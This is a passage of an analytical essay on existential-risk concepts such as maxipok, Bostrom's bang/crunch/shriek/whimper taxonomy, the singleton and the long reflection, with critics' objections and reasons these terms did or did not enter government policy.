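The maxipok rule is to "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Bostrom contrasted it with "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can eliminate every existential risk, so the worst case is always extinction. Someone following maximin would therefore choose whatever action is best if extinction is near.

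Nick Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims. He wanted it to steer donors away from "feel-good projects" and towards preventing the worst disasters.

The most careful rejection comes from people who share his concern for the distant future. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks a baseline in which the money or time goes to waste. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the action adds:

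(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Maxipok includes only the first term, the value of making survival more likely, and omits the second, the value of making the surviving world better or worse.

In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but make all of the future 5% worse by locking in authoritarian control and reducing cultural diversity. Removing the risk adds 1% of the future's value and the harms subtract 5%, for a net loss of 4%. Under maxipok, the world government is still the right choice. The government would be worth having here only if the original risk were above 5%, so the case against maxipok is weaker for someone who accepts Ord's estimate of one in six.

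Bostrom has defended the concept of existential risk by saying that it is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with few in between. The second term would then hardly matter. He suggested that many fairly good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible one.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt that an immortal dictator would come to do what is morally right. Such a dictator could learn what is right and not care, or could avoid learning it. Very rich people might also never run out of selfish things to buy, since some selfish wants, such as the wish to live as long as possible, have no limit. Those with money left over might spend it on mistaken ideals rather than on doing good.

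They also consider the view that value has an upper limit. A peaceful society of a hundred billion happy people might already be close to that limit, and few would risk near-certain extinction for a tiny chance of something better. They find this view attractive but insufficient to defend maxipok.

A person can accept that the far future matters morally and still reject the maxipok rule. Governments also have a practical reason not to adopt it. Maxipok ranks one aim above nearly all others, and voters would remove a government that acted on it, as Shulman and Thornley warned about similar reasoning.

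### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's names for the four kinds of existential disaster echo T. S. Eliot's poem *The Hollow Men*. In his definitions of them, "posthumanity" means a condition in which people or their successors have far greater abilities than humans have today.

| Name in 2002 | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples | Closest class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly | Nuclear war | Human extinction |
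| Crunch | Humans survive but can never become posthuman | Technological progress stops | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but only in a very narrow form | A repressive world regime | Flawed realisation |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what is valuable | Evolution favours beings without valuable lives | Subsequent ruination |

The whimper is the least familiar of these concepts. In one such scenario, digital minds evolve very fast because they can copy themselves almost instantly. Minds that spent resources on play or other hobbies would lose to those that spent everything on competing. The winners might do nothing that people now value, and might not even be conscious.

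The old names continued to appear in explanatory writing after Bostrom replaced them in 2013. Moore's *Bangs, whimpers, crunches and shrieks* (2016) introduced them to general readers, and the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference page for AI safety researchers, still presents them.

The main obstacle to official use is that the categories sort disasters by their final result, while governments organise their work by cause. A health ministry prepares for pandemics whether they would end in extinction or in permanent stagnation. Nuclear war could also fall into more than one category, because it might kill everyone or leave survivors who could never rebuild. The four categories were therefore of little use to RAND's assessment for the American government, which examined six hazards in turn.

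The hazards in Bostrom's "bang" category spread further than the name, as the National Intelligence Council's 2021 examples of existential risk showed. Congress named supervolcanoes in the 2022 Act, although Bostrom had left them out because he thought them too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. Officials could adopt and alter a list of hazards without accepting any theory of posthumanity.

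### The singleton

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can control its domain and prevent any threat to its supremacy. Bostrom set out the concept in a 2006 article. The agency could be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or a set of self-enforcing global norms.

The concept of a singleton is useful for asking whether anyone could solve problems that require global coordination, such as arms races. It is also useful for thinking about the danger that a bad singleton might last forever. Bryan Caplan, an economist who wrote the chapter on totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, suggested that an eternity of totalitarian rule might be worse than extinction.

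Political scientists had little need for Bostrom's term "singleton" because they already had words for most of what it covers, including "world government", "hegemony" and "empire". Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the modern study of international relations, argued decades before Bostrom that modern transport, communications and weapons made it technically possible to conquer the world and keep it conquered.

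The breadth of "singleton" is also a disadvantage. It puts a world democracy and a world tyranny in one category, although most political writers care mainly about the difference between them. In his 2019 article on the vulnerable world hypothesis, written for policy readers, Bostrom mainly used "global governance", a phrase they already used.

### The long reflection

The long reflection is a proposed period, after humanity has made itself safe, for working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling space. *Quotes about the long reflection*, posted the day Ord's *The Precipice* came out in 2020, traces the idea to informal statements in 2018, including one by MacAskill.

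Supporters of the long reflection disagree widely about how long it should last. Ord suggested centuries or more, while other proposals that Hanson quotes range from thousands of years to millions. No government has lasted more than a small fraction of the longer periods.

Hanson's main objection to the long reflection is that it would be hard to enforce safely. Many small choices, made by people who influence one another, add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes him as saying that preventing such change for centuries would take much more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war, asteroid strikes or pandemics. The reflection might therefore need a world authority powerful enough to be an existential danger itself.

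*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress could damage people's ability to reason and to improve their morals, which would defeat the purpose of the pause.

Both objections are strongest against a halt to nearly all major change, and weaker against a version that would postpone only a few decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends moral debate before any "lock-in", the point at which institutions or values become effectively permanent. It suggests a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space, and clauses that would require governments to renew major treaties on space or on the rights of digital beings. Diplomats could negotiate such measures without agreeing to a million-year pause. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already forbids countries from claiming territory in space, though its drafters had Cold War rivalries in mind.

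### The lesser information hazards

Bostrom's 2011 article names more than twenty types of information hazard, some of which already have everyday names. For example, a "spoiler hazard" is the risk of learning how a match or a story ends, and people commonly call such information a spoiler.

Other concepts described phenomena that already had technical names in other fields. Bostrom's health insurance example of an "information asymmetry hazard" is a case of what economists have long called adverse selection, and they have models of when it makes a market shrink or collapse. His "template hazard" covers examples that people copy. Suicide researchers have used "Werther effect" since 1974 for one such case, suicides that follow publicity about an earlier one, and in 2000 the World Health Organization issued advice for journalists on reporting suicide.

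In both cases the older concept came with evidence and remedies for a particular problem, while Bostrom deliberately offered only a vocabulary. His terms might help someone notice that insurance, journalism and virology share a problem. But the people best placed to use the terms gain least from them, because an insurer, for example, has little reason to compare its problem with a virologist's.

### *Democratising Risk* and its critics

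Cremer and Kemp argue that a particular moral outlook shaped the field's concepts from the start. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three parts:

- transhumanism, which values the exploration of posthuman ways of living
- total utilitarianism
- strong longtermism, on which the best choice in some situations is the one with the best effects on the distant future

They describe this as an ideal type, so a writer can fit it without holding every view it includes. Their main evidence of its influence is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which puts a billion years of sustainable and fair life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. They expect most people to find that strange.

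The outlook also seems uncommon. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Neither survey measured the wider public's views, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on them.

Ord tried to avoid the problem by leaving "potential" undefined until the long reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect humanity's potential without first deciding what would destroy it. Even calling a future dystopian requires a judgement about value. They concede that nearly everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, such as a nuclear winter. Ord's approach therefore works for extinction and similar disasters, but not for technological stagnation, which some people would welcome.

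They would therefore separate the scientific study of extinction and catastrophe from the ethical question of which futures are best. They also want the public to deliberate about which risks to take, so that a small group of scholars and donors does not decide for everyone.

The worry about extreme measures has some basis in Bostrom's 2002 article. He argued that states should be ready, as a last resort, to attack a country that refused to regulate a sufficiently dangerous technology, even if that country had used no violence. He also wrote that, for humankind as a whole, the worst disasters in history, including the world wars, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". A humanitarian agency would find it hard to adopt vocabulary associated with that comparison.

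Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Cremer and Kemp announced the paper, made several objections. One thought it covered too much and often claimed that problems existed without supporting the claim. The same reader said it did not address how a democratic process could include future generations. Another objected to the suggestion that a long future without industry might be acceptable, saying that nearly half of all children would die young. Cremer answered the first criticism by saying that the issues were connected and that the paper was meant to point out unanswered questions.

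Another reply was that people with much more ordinary values would reach similar conclusions. Someone might want eight billion unmodified humans to live on Earth for another 100,000 years, but give future people only 1% of the weight of present ones. Those future years of life would still count for about 25 times as much as the remaining years of everyone alive today, assuming 40 years each. This is a good answer on extinction because it depends on neither transhumanism nor space settlement, but it does not support the part of Bostrom's definition that treats stagnation as a catastrophe.

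The dispute also concerned funding. Cremer and Kemp wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop their paper for fear it would offend funders. Several grantmakers replied publicly that they would not penalise such criticism, and MacAskill offered to fund more of it. If this fear was common, some concepts may have met less criticism inside the field than they would have outside it.

### Testing the explanations

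A concept that rests on a contested moral premise can still spread if people can use it without that premise. Congress kept the part of Bostrom's definition of existential risk about extinction and dropped the part about lost potential. Maxipok cannot be adapted this way, because the contested premise, that reducing existential risk should come first, is the whole rule. The long reflection has a similar difficulty, since it makes sense only to people who think humanity should settle questions of value before expanding.

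An older rival term does not always stop a new one from spreading, either. "Dual-use research" was well established in biosecurity when Lewis and colleagues introduced "information hazard" to the field. The newer term still entered American policy, perhaps because it describes a danger from knowledge itself. "Singleton" adds less to the concepts political scientists already had.

Concepts can gain little traction even when they guide action. Maxipok is a rule about what to aim for, and the principle of conformity is a rule about when to hold back. "Existential risk" is only a category, yet it spread much further than either. An official can attach almost any policy to a category but has less room to adapt an instruction.

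Damage to the field's reputation is the hardest explanation to test. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. Either event could have made outsiders reluctant to use the field's language.

The timing rules out this explanation for some of the failures. Bostrom had dropped the bangs and whimpers by 2013, and Hanson rejected the long reflection in 2021. Differential technological development was renamed after both events, but Sandbrink and colleagues' published abstract gives no reason for the change.

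Official use also continued. The Pact for the Future used the phrase "existential risks" in September 2024, though its negotiators may not have connected it with Bostrom. The following month, 21 months after Bostrom's apology, RAND's assessment for the American government cited his 2002 definition.

Some academic critics object to the field's associations. In *Radical Philosophy*, Crary (2023) discusses the complaint that longtermists flatter their wealthy donors and ignore where the money came from. Crary considers this correct but "desperately incomplete", because an uncritical attitude towards existing political and economic institutions is built into longtermism itself. A critic who shares this view would have reason to reject the field's concepts even if the donors had done nothing wrong.

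A better test would compare how often outsiders used "existential risk" and a more neutral term, such as "global catastrophic risk", before and after the controversies. Even that would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the public argument about AI that followed made "existential risk" far more common. That increase could easily hide any decline caused by the scandals.
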